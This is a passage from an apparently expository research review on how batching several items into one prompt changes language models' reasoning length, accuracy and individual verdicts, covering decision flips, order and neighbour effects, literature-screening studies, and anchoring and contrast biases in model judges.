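Models can reason much less and still answer almost as accurately. The largest cut in reasoning length in the main experiments was 74%, for Gemini 3 Flash on graduate-level science questions in a second turn. Its accuracy fell from 89.6% to 88.7%.

### Batches that cost little or help

Models can stay accurate in much larger batches when the task is simple labelling. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026), eight commercial models labelled 3,962 tweets in batches of up to 1,000. The models judged, for example, whether a tweet was about content moderation and which topic it covered. Six of the eight stayed within 2 points of their single-tweet accuracy in batches of up to 100. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points, even in batches of 1,000. Average accuracy can stay steady even when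 individual labels change, because labels that become wrong can be offset by others that become right.

Several models identified a tweet's topic *more* accurately in large batches. Pipal and colleagues suggest that the other tweets helped show where one category ends and the next begins. If so, those tweets were informative, and the models' confidence should have risen.

The two exceptions were GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which lost 27 to 36 points in the largest batches and often gave responses that the researchers' program could not read. They were the only models with reasoning switched on, but they also ran at a higher temperature, which makes output more random, so reasoning may not be the cause.

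Pipal and colleagues also tested the effect of prompt length separately from the number of questions. Asking 25 questions about each tweet instead of one lowered the accuracy of seven of the models by 1.6 to 6.1 points. But when a prompt asked only four questions and background text made it just as long, accuracy was about the same as with a short prompt that asked the same four. This seems to conflict with the finding that adding Shakespeare's plays to a prompt lowers accuracy. The results would both make sense if irrelevant text lowers accuracy mainly by shortening the model's reasoning, since labelling a tweet needs little or no reasoning.

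Even reasoning models sometimes answer more accurately in batches. In *Reasoning Under Constraint*, Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 on 13 benchmarks. Asking questions in batches of 15 instead of one at a time cut reasoning by 76% and raised average accuracy from 75.0% to 78.2%. In one analysis, expressions of doubt such as "wait" fell from 21 to 1. *Reasoning Shift* treats the loss of such words as a loss of useful checking, but Srivastava and colleagues argue that the models had been doubting answers that were already right. On some questions asked alone, a model kept doubting until it ran out of tokens and gave no answer, which counted as wrong.

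This rule makes batches look better by comparison, and the results are less certain than they appear. One dataset, on which DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 71% to 97%, accounts for more than a third of that model's average gain. Each benchmark supplied only 100 questions, which take about seven responses in batches of 15, so one bad response can spoil many answers. The margins of error are calculated as if every answer were independent. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, warn that this assumption can make reliability estimates overconfident when earlier tasks affect later ones.

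The two studies of DeepSeek-R1 found opposite effects on GPQA. Srivastava and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 80% when questions were asked alone to 91% in batches of 15, while Pan and colleagues found that it fell from 70.2% to 60.7% with only five questions. The small sample and the treatment of unfinished answers may explain part of the difference, but probably not all.

### Which questions suffer

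*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, 2026) gives the best account of when batching lowers accuracy. The researchers selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts when each was asked alone, then combined them into batches. A few lucky guesses would pass this selection and exaggerate the later drop, so the researchers measured accuracy again in separate runs with each question asked alone. Accuracy was still lower in batches on every dataset except two that needed little reasoning, one of which consisted of factual questions with one-word or numerical answers.

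The models cut their reasoning by about the same proportion on long and short questions. In a batch of k questions, the reasoning per question was roughly:

reasoning in the batch ≈ reasoning alone × k^(−0.54)

By this formula, a question gets 55% of its usual reasoning in a batch of three and 29% in a batch of ten. The formula uses the median exponent; individual exponents ranged from −0.88 to −0.04 across models and datasets.

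Cutting reasoning by the same proportion can hurt accuracy on some questions more than others. For example, one question might need 500 tokens of reasoning and get 2,000 when asked alone, while another needs 5,000 and gets 8,000. In a batch of ten, the first still gets about 580, which is enough, but the second gets only about 2,300, so the model probably answers it wrong. In the experiments, accuracy fell most on the questions that got the longest reasoning when asked alone. The same pattern appeared when the researchers cut the reasoning short themselves, which supports the idea that lost reasoning causes the errors.

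This explains why accuracy holds up under batching for tweets and school word problems but not for olympiad problems. It also allows for accuracy gains where a model reasons far more than it needs to. It doesn't explain skipped questions or the extra harm from mixing datasets, and Li and colleagues don't know why models shorten their reasoning. Training also affects how much accuracy a model loses. Three versions of the open model OLMo 3 7B, from successive stages of its training, shortened their reasoning by similar amounts, but the final version lost much less accuracy.

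Frontier models lose less accuracy, but they still lose some. On GPQA questions that Claude Opus 5 had solved alone three times out of three, its accuracy fell by about 7 points when it answered ten at once. In random batches of six GPQA questions, its accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.7%. The second drop was probably smaller because the batches were smaller, and because gains on some questions in a random batch can offset losses on others, while accuracy can only fall on questions the model always solves alone. These figures come from one benchmark, with the model's reasoning effort set to medium.

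A given model tends to lose accuracy on the same questions whatever the batch size. Li and colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.81 between a question's losses in batches of different sizes, but only 0.24 between its losses in different models. To stay calibrated, a model would therefore need to lower its confidence in its answers to those particular questions. Suppose that in a batch of ten, accuracy falls by 35 points on two questions and stays the same on the other eight, so the average loss is 7 points. A model that lowered its confidence by 7 points on every answer would have no distortion on average. But relative to answering each question alone, its confidence would be 7 points too low on the eight questions where accuracy stayed the same and 28 points too high on the two where it fell.

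## How much does a verdict depend on the other items in the prompt?

A model's accuracy can stay the same when the other items in the prompt change, even if many of its decisions change. Suppose it judges 100 comments twice, with different neighbours each time, and makes 25 mistakes both times. If it gets only 15 of the same comments wrong both times, it changed its decision on 20 others, 10 that it got wrong only the first time and 10 that it got wrong only the second. A *flip* is a change in a yes-or-no decision when only the context differs.

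Xie and Alanwar ran the most detailed study of flips so far. They recorded the models' verdicts and their token probabilities but never asked a model to state its confidence.

### What separability means

In a batch of fixed size, an item's context has three parts. The *slot* (s) is the item's position, the *membership* (N) is the set of neighbours that share the prompt, and the *order* (ω) is the sequence in which those neighbours appear. Let Y_i(c) be the verdict on item i in the context c = (s, N, ω). The model's verdicts are separable if

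Y_i(c) = Y_i(c′)

for every item i and every two contexts c and c′. A decision records only whether the verdict reaches some threshold, so decisions can be separable even when verdicts are not. If a model changes its rating of a review from four stars to five, it still counts the review as positive.

Suppose the model answers "yes" on item i with probability p_i when the item appears in a random batch. Two independent random batches then give different decisions with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i). For example, a comment that the model flags as harmful in nine batches out of ten has a flip probability of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. The flip rate is the average of this probability over all items. Without rounding noise in the computation, the flip rate is zero only if every item gets the same decision in every batch.

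### Shuffling 2,000 items

Xie and Alanwar gave five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters three tasks of 2,000 items each. The models rated the harm in social media comments on a five-level scale, graded short science answers as incorrect, partially correct or correct, and guessed a review's star rating from its text. The yes-or-no decisions were whether a comment was at least a personal insult or harassment, whether an answer was fully correct, and whether a review had four or more stars. Each model judged every item alone and three times in a batch of 25, with the batches independently randomized each time. The models always chose the most probable token, without random sampling.

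Any small edit to a prompt changes some decisions. To measure this, the researchers kept the same batches of items but renamed the labels (m0 instead of c0) or reworded the instruction. They also ran the same prompts one at a time instead of in parallel, which affects only rounding. The rounding differences alone changed 0.5% to 2.1% of the harm and grading decisions.

The table shows how many decisions changed in a new random batch, with the largest change from any of these baselines in brackets. The last four rows come from a follow-up that used larger models and left out the star ratings.

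| Model | Harm | Grading | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% (4.6%) | 12.9% (4.7%) | 3.9% (2.2%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5% (6.2%) | 11.7% (4.6%) | 3.6% (1.7%) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13.0% (4.4%) | 10.7% (4.2%) | 2.9% (1.4%) |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.7% (5.9%) | 21.7% (8.4%) | 3.5% (2.1%) |
| GLM-4-9B | 16.2% (6.5%) | 15.6% (8.0%) | 2.9% (1.3%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.0% (3.8%) | 9.1% (2.8%) | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.6% (5.5%) | 10.3% (4.7%) | – |
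| Gemma-4-31B | 8.4% (2.6%) | 5.9% (1.8%) | – |
| GLM-4-32B | 11.1% (3.2%) | 10.6% (4.3%) | – |

A new batch changed 11% to 22% of the smaller models' decisions on harm and grading, compared with 4.2% to 8.4% under the baselines. It changed fewer of the larger models' decisions (6% to 15%), but still more than twice as many as the baselines did.

Star ratings are the exception. A new batch changed the written rating of 16% to 21% of reviews, but mostly to a neighbouring rating on the same side of the threshold. The task was also much easier, as the models' ratings separated positive from negative reviews with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 to 0.83 on the other two tasks. Before the runs, the researchers set a minimum effect that would count as evidence of a general effect, and none of the five models reached it on star ratings. The researchers therefore claim a general effect only for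 ambiguous judgements.

Smaller batches helped only modestly. The share of harm and grading decisions that differed from those made on each item alone was 9% to 16% with five items in a prompt and 12% to 23% with fifty.

### Why accuracy barely changes

Batching changed the smaller models' AUROC on harm and grading by between −0.033 and +0.010 compared with judging items alone. AUROC measures how well the verdicts separate the comments people called harmful, or the answers they called correct, from the rest. A change that small would pass many validation checks.

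The example of the 100 comments shows why. If the two conditions have error rates e_A and e_B, and the model gets a share e_AB of items wrong in both, then

flip rate = e_A + e_B − 2e_AB

Accuracy determines the first two terms but gives little information about the third. In this study, error rates at the decision threshold were 20% to 38%. At those rates, accuracy could be equal with no flips at all, or with flips on 41% to 74% of items.

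AUROC also doesn't capture changes in how readily a model answers "yes". Gemma-4-E4B flagged 49% of the comments as harmful when given one per prompt and 31% when given batches, while its AUROC rose slightly. The direction of the shift varied by model. In a separate sample, Gemma flagged 58% of comments aimed at a race when given one per prompt and 35% in batches, while GLM-4-9B's rate rose from 49% to 55%.

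Search models with nearly equal overall quality can also differ in how consistently they judge individual passages. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) studied models that score 20 passages per prompt for relevance to a query. Five trained models scored within 0.010 of each other on a standard measure of how well the top ten results are ranked. But when the researchers shuffled the candidates and kept every passage above a fixed score, the sets that each model kept overlapped by only 66% to 84%, depending on the model. The shuffling also changed which passages shared a prompt, so order is only part of the cause.

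### Confident verdicts flip too

One might expect flips only where a model is unsure. Xie and Alanwar give a counterexample from the grading task. The question was how an organism's range of tolerance relates to its optimum condition, and a student wrote, "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance." The human grade was "correct". This is what Qwen3-4B made of the answer:

| Context | Verdict | Token confidence |
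|---|---|---|
| Alone | Correct | 0.97 |
| Batch A | Partially correct | 1.00 |
| Batch A, items renamed | Partially correct | 1.00 |
| Batch A, instruction reworded | Partially correct | 1.00 |
| Batch B | Partially correct | 0.85 |
| Batch C | Correct | 1.00 |

Someone who accepted every verdict with a token confidence above 0.95 would accept both "correct" from the prompt with one answer and "partially correct" from batch A. Repeating batch A with small changes to the prompt would not reveal the problem either, because the verdict stays the same until the batch changes.

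A model counts as sure of an item here if it gave one of the two decisions a probability of at least 0.9 when it judged the item alone. On harm and grading, the models' decisions changed between two random batches 14% to 38% of the time for items they were unsure about, and 6% to 21% of the time even for items they were sure about.

Items the model is sure about can account for most of the flips because there are usually more of them. Suppose a model is unsure about 100 of 1,000 items and sure about the other 900. If 30% of the unsure items and 12% of the sure ones flip, that makes 30 unsure flips and 108 sure ones. Sending only the unsure items to a human would miss more than three quarters of the flips. The actual share of unsure items ranged from 2.4% to 47.8% across models and tasks, so this filter would work much better for some models than for others.

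### Order, slot and membership

Xie and Alanwar tested which part of the context matters by changing the batch in four ways. They shuffled an item's neighbours while keeping the item in its slot, shuffled the whole batch, replaced the neighbours while keeping the item in its slot, or drew a completely new batch. Subtracting one condition's flip rate from another's isolates the effect of a single part.

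For Qwen3-8B on the harm task, a completely new batch flipped 14.9% of decisions, averaged over the three divisions. Shuffling the whole batch without changing its members flipped 12.8%, so changing the members adds 2.1 points. Replacing an item's neighbours but keeping its slot flipped 13.0%, so changing the slot adds 1.9 points. Of the remaining 11 points, about 10 come from the order of the neighbours. The rest comes from an interaction, as the effect of the neighbours depends on the item's slot.

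Order was the largest part of the variation for every model on both tasks. Order also accounted for 42% to 69% of the variation in an underlying score (the next part explains this scale), and the slot accounted for 9% to 32%. Membership accounted for 11% to 22% in a later experiment that measured it more precisely. The interaction was small and never clearly different from zero.

The researchers first overestimated the effect of membership, meaning which other items are in the batch. The measure they had chosen before the runs gave too much weight to the first slot, where verdicts are unusually stable. With the right weights, the result was borderline by the criterion they had set in advance. In the later experiment, which put every batch in nine different orders, membership affected verdicts for all five models on both tasks. This effect matters because voting over reorderings of the same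 batch cannot remove it.

When the other items changed places, the verdict on the item in the first slot flipped 4.0% of the time, compared with 9.9% to 11.8% for the other slots tested. This difference is a clue to the mechanism, because the first item is the only one the model judges with no earlier verdicts in the context.

### Why a small influence flips many decisions

A simple model explains how the context can have little effect on scores and a large effect on decisions. Suppose each item has a hidden score, and the language model answers "yes" if the score is above a cut-off. Changing the other items in the prompt shifts the score a little, which can flip the decision only if the score was closer to the cut-off than the size of the shift. If the typical shift doubles, roughly twice as many items flip. The number of flips is therefore roughly proportional to the standard deviation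 of the shifts, which is the square root of the variance that the context adds.

For an exact formula, assume that an item's scores in two batches follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation ρ. The share of the variance that comes from the context is D = 1 − ρ. If the cut-off is at the median, so that half of all items get a "yes", then

flip rate = arccos(1 − D) / π

The formula can be understood geometrically by picturing the two scores as measurements along two directions separated by an angle whose cosine is ρ. The chance that the scores fall on opposite sides of the median is that angle divided by 180°.

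If the context contributes 1% of the variance, the flip rate is arccos(0.99)/π, or 4.5%, which is about one decision in 22. If it contributes 10%, the flip rate is arccos(0.90)/π, or 14.4%. Ten times the variance produces only about 3.2 times as many flips.

AUROC, by contrast, falls roughly in proportion to the variance the batch contributes. Suppose a model's scores, averaged over many batches, have an AUROC of 0.80. If the batch contributes 10% of the variance among items with the same label, the AUROC in single batches is about 0.79, but up to 14% of the decisions on those items flip between batches.

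Xie and Alanwar estimate that D is between 0.06 and 0.24 on harm and grading, and between 0.005 and 0.008 on stars. They derive these values from the flips, so reproducing the flip rates doesn't test the formula. A better test is whether it predicts the share of items that receive at least one differing decision across several batches. With six batches, this share was between 24.5% and 49.9% on harm and grading, and the predictions were off by only 0.4 points on average. With fifteen batches, the real share was 1.8 points higher than predicted. This suggests that the context affects some items more than others, whereas the formula assumes that it adds the same variance to all.

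### The neighbours' texts and the model's own verdicts

Neighbours can influence a verdict through their texts or through the verdicts the model has already written about them. These normally change together, since different texts lead to different verdicts. Xie and Alanwar separated them by editing the model's output partway through. For each task, they placed each of 200 target items among 24 random neighbours, in the middle or at the end of the batch, and stopped the model just before it wrote the target's verdict. They then replaced the earlier verdicts, the neighbours' texts, or both with those from a different batch, and read the probabilities for the target's verdict again.

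The table shows how many target decisions on harm and grading changed, as a range across the five smaller models and the two tasks.

| Edit | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Earlier verdicts from another batch | 7–23% |
| Neighbours' texts from another batch | 9–26% |
| Both from another batch | 9–22% |
| The model's own earlier verdicts, shuffled | 5–19% |
| Earlier verdicts replaced by those the neighbours get alone | 2–12% |
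| Every neighbour's text replaced by a dash | 12–41% |
| Target answered first | 6–22% |

Both channels matter about equally. Shuffling the verdicts kept their mix the same, so the result shows that it matters which neighbour received which verdict. The experiment also shows that earlier decisions have an effect of their own, which the studies of asylum judges and loan officers could not fully establish. Whether an earlier decision makes the next one more or less likely to match it is a separate question.

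Replacing both the texts and the verdicts usually changed *fewer* decisions than replacing only one of them, probably because replacing only one leaves verdicts that do not match the texts, and the mismatch itself affects the model's answers. In 8.7% of the cases, the probability of a "yes" in both matching contexts was more than 0.2 above, or more than 0.2 below, its value in both mismatched ones. In nearly all of these cases, the mismatched values were closer to 0.5, so the mismatch had made the model less certain. The first two rows of the table therefore probably overstate how much the texts and the verdicts each affect decisions in ordinary output, where they always match.

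The editing itself added little error. When the researchers stopped the model and changed nothing, it gave the same verdict as before in 97.8% to 99.5% of cases.

### Is the verdict on an item alone the right one?

On harm and grading, 10.9% to 19.8% of items got a different decision in a random batch than they got alone. Most of this difference is systematic, since the majority decision across fifteen random batches still differed from the decision alone for 8.4% to 17.8% of items. These differences don't show that the decision alone is the correct one.

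Xie and Alanwar themselves give two reasons to resist this. The first is that judging an item alone is just one more context. They adjusted the threshold in each batch so that "yes" decisions were equally common whether items were judged alone or in a batch. The decision on an item judged alone then disagreed with the majority of thirteen batches on 10.4% of items, while the decision in a single batch disagreed with the majority of thirteen others on 11.0%. By this measure, the decision made alone is no more of an outlier than the decision in any one batch.

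The second reason is that a verdict given in a batch can differ from the verdict given alone and still be correct. Where the verdict alone differed from the majority verdict across fifteen batches, the researchers checked which one matched the human label. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the majority was right more often, in one case for 83% of the disputed items. For the larger models, AUROC on the harm task was 0.011 to 0.057 higher in batches than alone. When these models saw comments one at a time, they rated 36% to 52% of them at the same level of harm, so they distinguished between them less well.

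Flips are therefore objectionable because they are arbitrary, even when they do no harm on average. A comment stays up or comes down depending on which other comments were in the queue. Pipal and colleagues consider batches of 25 to 100 tweets safe for most models, and argue that the error from batching is smaller than the disagreement between trained human coders, which was 6% to 21% in their data. But they measured a change in accuracy. They shuffled the tweets once and used the same order throughout, so their experiment could not show how many labels would change if the tweets were batched differently.

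A researcher estimating what share of tweets mention a topic can tolerate flips that cancel out, but a student whose grade depends on one verdict can't. A shift like Gemma's, from 49% to 31%, would distort the researcher's estimate too.

### Screening papers for reviews

The best independent evidence comes from systematic reviews, which try to find every study on a question. Reviewers first screen titles and abstracts to decide which papers to read in full, and if they exclude a relevant paper at this stage, it is usually lost. When language models do the screening, the number of items per prompt varies. *Retrieval-to-abstraction LLM-assisted literature synthesis* put 25 titles in each prompt for all its screening tasks. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* gave each abstract its own prompt so that earlier decisions could not influence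 later ones.

Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, compared putting one paper in each prompt with putting in 20, using 6,642 papers from five software engineering reviews. Switching from one to 20 changed 5.6% to 26.7% of Llama 3.3 70B's decisions, depending on the review, and 1.3% to 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's.

In one of the reviews, Llama's F2 score rose from 0.37 to 0.46 in batches, even though most of the decisions that changed got worse. F2 combines precision and recall but gives more weight to recall. In batches, the model included 101 more papers, of which only 29 were relevant, and dropped 13, all of them relevant. So 29 decisions improved and 85 got worse. F2 still rose because only 71 of the review's 2,048 papers were relevant, and a net gain of 16 relevant papers outweighed the 72 irrelevant ones the model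 added.

The direction of the change seemed to depend on how many papers were relevant. The table shows, in percentage points, how batching changed the share of papers each model included.

| Relevant papers in the review | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | +7.8 | −0.7 |
| 3.5% | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| 10.5% | +3.5 | −0.3 |
| 17.4% | +10.5 | +6.0 |
| 53.0% | −25.3 | −11.0 |

When judging papers in batches, Llama included more where few were relevant and far fewer where about half were. Hida and colleagues suggest that batching may move it towards including a middling share of papers. This would resemble people's tendency, described by range-frequency theory, to use each rating about equally often. In the first review, a batch of 20 contains fewer than one relevant paper on average, so a model that tends to include a few from every batch would include too many. But only one review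 had a high share of relevant papers, which is too little to establish the pattern. Stating the true share in the prompt changed none of Llama's 6,642 decisions in batches.

The study used one arrangement of the batches and did not repeat any condition, so it can't separate the effect of the papers' order from the effect of which papers were batched together, or measure random variation directly. Random variation is probably small for Llama, because *Beyond Accuracy* (Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata, 2026), an earlier study of screening with one paper per prompt, found that the same model had exactly the same accuracy in five repeated runs. This is less certain for GPT-5-mini. Adding the sentence about the share of relevant papers changed up to 6.3% of its decisions on single papers and up to 9.3% in batches, so part of the apparent effect of batching may be sensitivity to any change in the prompt.

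Random variation was large in another comparison. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) had ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking screen 1,131 papers about the social meaning of gaze, either in files of about 100 or all at once. The model found 82.6% of the papers known to be relevant when it worked through the smaller files and 66.8% when it got everything together. The two runs disagreed on 17.5% of the papers, but two runs with the same smaller files also disagreed on 8.3%, nearly half as many. The researchers used the public web interface and did not design the comparison to isolate the effect of batch size.

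Flips between the two identical runs also largely canceled out. The first run found 14 relevant papers that the second missed, and the second found 15 that the first missed, so their overall recall was almost the same.

Other screening results look reassuring because they report only totals. Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, tested four commercial models on 790 papers about stem cell treatment after heart attacks, in batches of up to 790. Gemini 2.5 Pro found at least 98% of the relevant papers at every batch size. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 85% when given one paper at a time and 98% in batches of 200, while GPT-5 mini fell from 88% in batches of 200 to 48% in batches of 400. The researchers kept the papers in the same random order and did not report how many individual decisions changed. Their prompt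 also told the models to include any paper from the same study as one already included. Under that rule, an earlier paper in the batch can be a good reason to change the verdict on a later one, so the verdicts were not meant to be independent.

### Which models the evidence covers

Xie and Alanwar applied their full design only to the five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. On the four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion, they repeated the main comparison and the decomposition on harm and grading, but not the editing experiment. If a Qwen3 model had a mode that writes out reasoning before answering, they switched it off. They tested no GPT, Claude or Gemini model.

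The effect did appear in one closed model, Jev 1.13, which moderates Chinese video comments in batches of 16. On two public test sets, batching changed 9.2% and 10.7% of its decisions, while repeating the same batches changed 1.7% and 1.5%. The model judges each comment separately with the whole batch in the prompt, so its earlier verdicts cannot be the cause. Misidentifying the comment to judge does not seem to be the cause either, because the effect remained when the researchers quoted the target comment in the question and when they checked that the model could copy it word for word.

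It is unclear whether even larger models would be more stable. In the Qwen3 family, larger size reduced the effect of trivial edits much more than the effect of other items in the batch. In one sample of comments, renaming the label changed 24.2% of decisions for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, 3.2% for the one with 4 billion and 1.1% for the one with 8 billion. Batching changed 24.0%, 12.9% and 12.8% of decisions, respectively. On the main harm sample, batching changed 12.0% of decisions at 14 billion parameters and 17.0% at 32 billion. However, Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4-32B changed fewer decisions between batches than smaller models in their families. The screening studies include commercial models, but no study combines several random arrangements of the batches with repeated runs of the same prompts, which would be needed to separate the effect of the other items from noise.

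## Does one answer pull the next towards it or push it away?

Xie and Alanwar's editing experiment showed that a model's earlier verdicts influence its later ones, but it did not establish the direction. One acceptance could make the next more likely, so that a single lenient verdict can start a run of acceptances, or less likely, so that a proposal can be rejected merely because it follows a good one. Experiments on models have found both effects, known as assimilation and contrast, but they measured verdicts, scores and token probabilities rather than stated confidence.

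### Fewer acceptances after an acceptance

The clearest evidence for contrast comes from *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026). Li and Ding gave three commercial models the same 30 research proposals in a single prompt, and each model accepted or rejected them in turn. They did this with the proposals in 200 random orders, which produced 6,000 verdicts per model.

Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of the proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. The difference is 6.4 points, with a 95% interval from 3.9 to 8.9.

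A small gap would appear even if no verdict affected another. Suppose a judge always accepts the same 20 proposals and always rejects the other 10. After an acceptance, 19 of the other 29 proposals are acceptable (65.5%). After a rejection, 20 of the other 29 are (69.0%). With 30 proposals, this artefact can produce a gap of at most about 3.4 points, which is below the low end of the interval, so it can't explain the whole difference.

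Li and Ding separated the influences with a logistic model, which works in log-odds. The log-odds of acceptance are the natural logarithm of the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. For Gemini they are ln(0.730/0.270) = 0.99 after a rejection and ln(0.666/0.334) = 0.69 after an acceptance, so the raw gap is about −0.30. In its simplest form, the model is

log-odds of acceptance = θ + β × (previous proposal accepted) + γ × (first slot) + u

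where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

- θ is the quality of the proposal by this judge's standards. Each proposal has its own value.
- β is the effect of the previous verdict. A negative value means contrast.
- γ applies only to the first proposal, which has no previous verdict.
- u is the strictness of the batch, a random amount that all 30 verdicts in one response share. A positive value means a lenient batch.

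For Gemini, β and γ were both −0.53. A proposal with a 73% chance of acceptance after a rejection therefore has a 61% chance after an acceptance or in the first slot. The fitted effect is larger than the raw gap partly because the raw figures mix lenient and strict batches. Acceptances often follow acceptances in a lenient batch, which shrinks the raw gap.

Strictness varied so much between batches that the same proposal would have an 84% chance of acceptance in a batch one standard deviation more lenient than average and a 58% chance in a batch one standard deviation stricter. Every batch contained the same 30 proposals, so the difference must come from their order or from random variation in the output.

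The other two models also showed contrast. For Claude Haiku 4.5, an acceptance one step back lowered the log-odds of accepting the current proposal by 1.06, one two steps back by 0.38, and one three steps back by 0.31. Being in the first slot raised them by 1.88. In a simulation of six equally good proposals that used Claude's one-step and first-slot effects, the judge accepted the first 91% of the time, the second 42% and the third 54%. GPT-5.4-mini showed effects from acceptances one and three steps back.

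Li and Ding present the formula as a useful approximation, not a description of what happens inside the models. They tested it on 100 new batches by predicting how often each pair of verdicts would occur one, two or three steps apart. Of the 36 observed frequencies, 34 fell within the predicted 95% ranges. But the experiment used only one set of 30 proposals, and Li and Ding warn against assuming that other tasks would show the same pattern.

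As with the asylum judges and loan officers, the contrast could come from the previous verdict or from the quality of the previous case. The formula includes only the verdict, so it can't separate these explanations. Proposals that the model accepted in some batches and rejected in others could help separate them, because the verdict differs while the text stays the same.

### Relevance scores after good and bad passages

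In an older experiment, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024, *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*) directly varied the quality of the earlier items. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models score passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query. Each batch began with four or eight passages that were either all highly relevant (3) or all irrelevant (0), and ended with four or eight passages whose correct score was 2. They ran 20 trials on each of ten topics.

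Both GPT models and the smaller Llama gave the same final passages lower scores when the opening ones were highly relevant. Human assessors do this too, and researchers call it *threshold priming* because the early documents seem to set the standard for the later ones. With four opening and four final passages, GPT-4 showed the effect on nine of the ten topics and the reverse on the tenth, which was about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation.

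The larger Llama model showed contrast only in the shortest batches. It showed no clear effect with four opening and eight final passages. With eight of each, it gave higher scores after relevant passages, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.049). The direction of the effect can therefore depend on the model and the batch length, even on the same task.

These models are now old, and a follow-up study doesn't establish how newer ones behave. *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* (Chen, Fang et al., 2025) tested whether assigning a personality to two Llama 3 models and GPT-3.5 would reduce the effect on 49 topics. It measured the size of the difference between the two kinds of batch but ignored its sign, so the results don't distinguish contrast from assimilation.

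### Towards a number in the prompt

Experiments that put a number in the prompt mostly find that the model's answer moves towards that number. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, adapted the wheel-of-fortune experiment for six small open models, the largest of which was Llama 2 7B. He computed the probability of every answer from 0% to 100%, then averaged the answers, weighted by their probabilities. Raising the number in the prompt, called the anchor, by 55 percentage points usually raised this average, but by very different amounts in different models. As in the original experiment, he also asked each model whether the true percentage was larger or smaller than the anchor, so the number was part of the question.

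In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) used numbers unrelated to the question. They wrote a sentence about a slot machine showing a low or high number, followed by one of 100 factual questions with nine numerical options. In the control prompts, a string of Xs of the same length replaced the number. The table shows how far the number moved the expected answer, as a share of the options' range.

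| Model | Low number | High number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −11% | +13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −14% | +20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4% | +4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −6% | +2% |

For a question with options from 15 to 49 days, a shift of 20% is about seven days. Low and high numbers seem to act through many of the same connections inside a model. When the researchers ranked each model's connections by their importance to the effect, about two thirds of the top 5% for low numbers were also in the top 5% for high ones.

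Reducing the options from nine to two turned assimilation into contrast in one model but not in another. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose among nine options, low numbers lowered its expected answer and high numbers raised it on 66% of the questions. With two options, this happened on only 2%. On average, a low number then raised the expected answer by 11% of the range, and a high number lowered it by 42%. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B showed assimilation on 87% of questions with two options and 85% with nine.

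A model's confidence in its answer also affects whether an anchor moves that answer. Owusu and colleagues summarise *Anchoring depends on confidence and post-training in language models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) as finding that confident models can resist an anchor even when they are wrong, while less confident models remain susceptible even when they are accurate.

An anchor plausibly moves uncertain answers more than confident ones. If it lowers the log-odds of the model's preferred answer by 0.5, a probability of 50% falls to 38%, but a probability of 99% falls only to 98.4%. Even so, Xie and Alanwar found that new batches also flipped some verdicts the models had given with high confidence.

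### An earlier score for the same text

Models that evaluate other models' work often see a score from a previous round. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested how such a score affects a model's own rating. Eight models rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew that score at random from 0 to 3.99, so it contained no information about the text.

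The table shows how this added information changed the average score and the share of texts that passed.

| Model | Change in score | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
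| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The changes in score are statistically clear for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. The rises in the pass rate for the last two models could be due to chance.

Lower scores after a low earlier score could come from assimilation or from the implication that the text had failed before. Every earlier score was below the pass mark, so the prompt always carried that implication, and a model might mark down any text with that history, whatever the number. If the model is assimilating to the number, an earlier score of 1.0 should lower the new score more than 3.9 does.

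GPT-4.1 gave a piece of creative writing an average score of 5.00 when the prompt mentioned neither a revision nor an earlier score, 4.80 when it only called the text a revision, and 4.36 when it also included an earlier score. Whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. On a summary, however, the model's score was about 0.8 points higher when the earlier score was 3.9 than when it was 1.0. Telling the model to disregard the earlier score removed the effect of its value, but scores still dropped by 0.46 points overall, compared with 0.43 without that instruction. The value of the earlier score and the history of failure may therefore have separate effects. The experiment did not test high earlier scores, which would help to separate the two.

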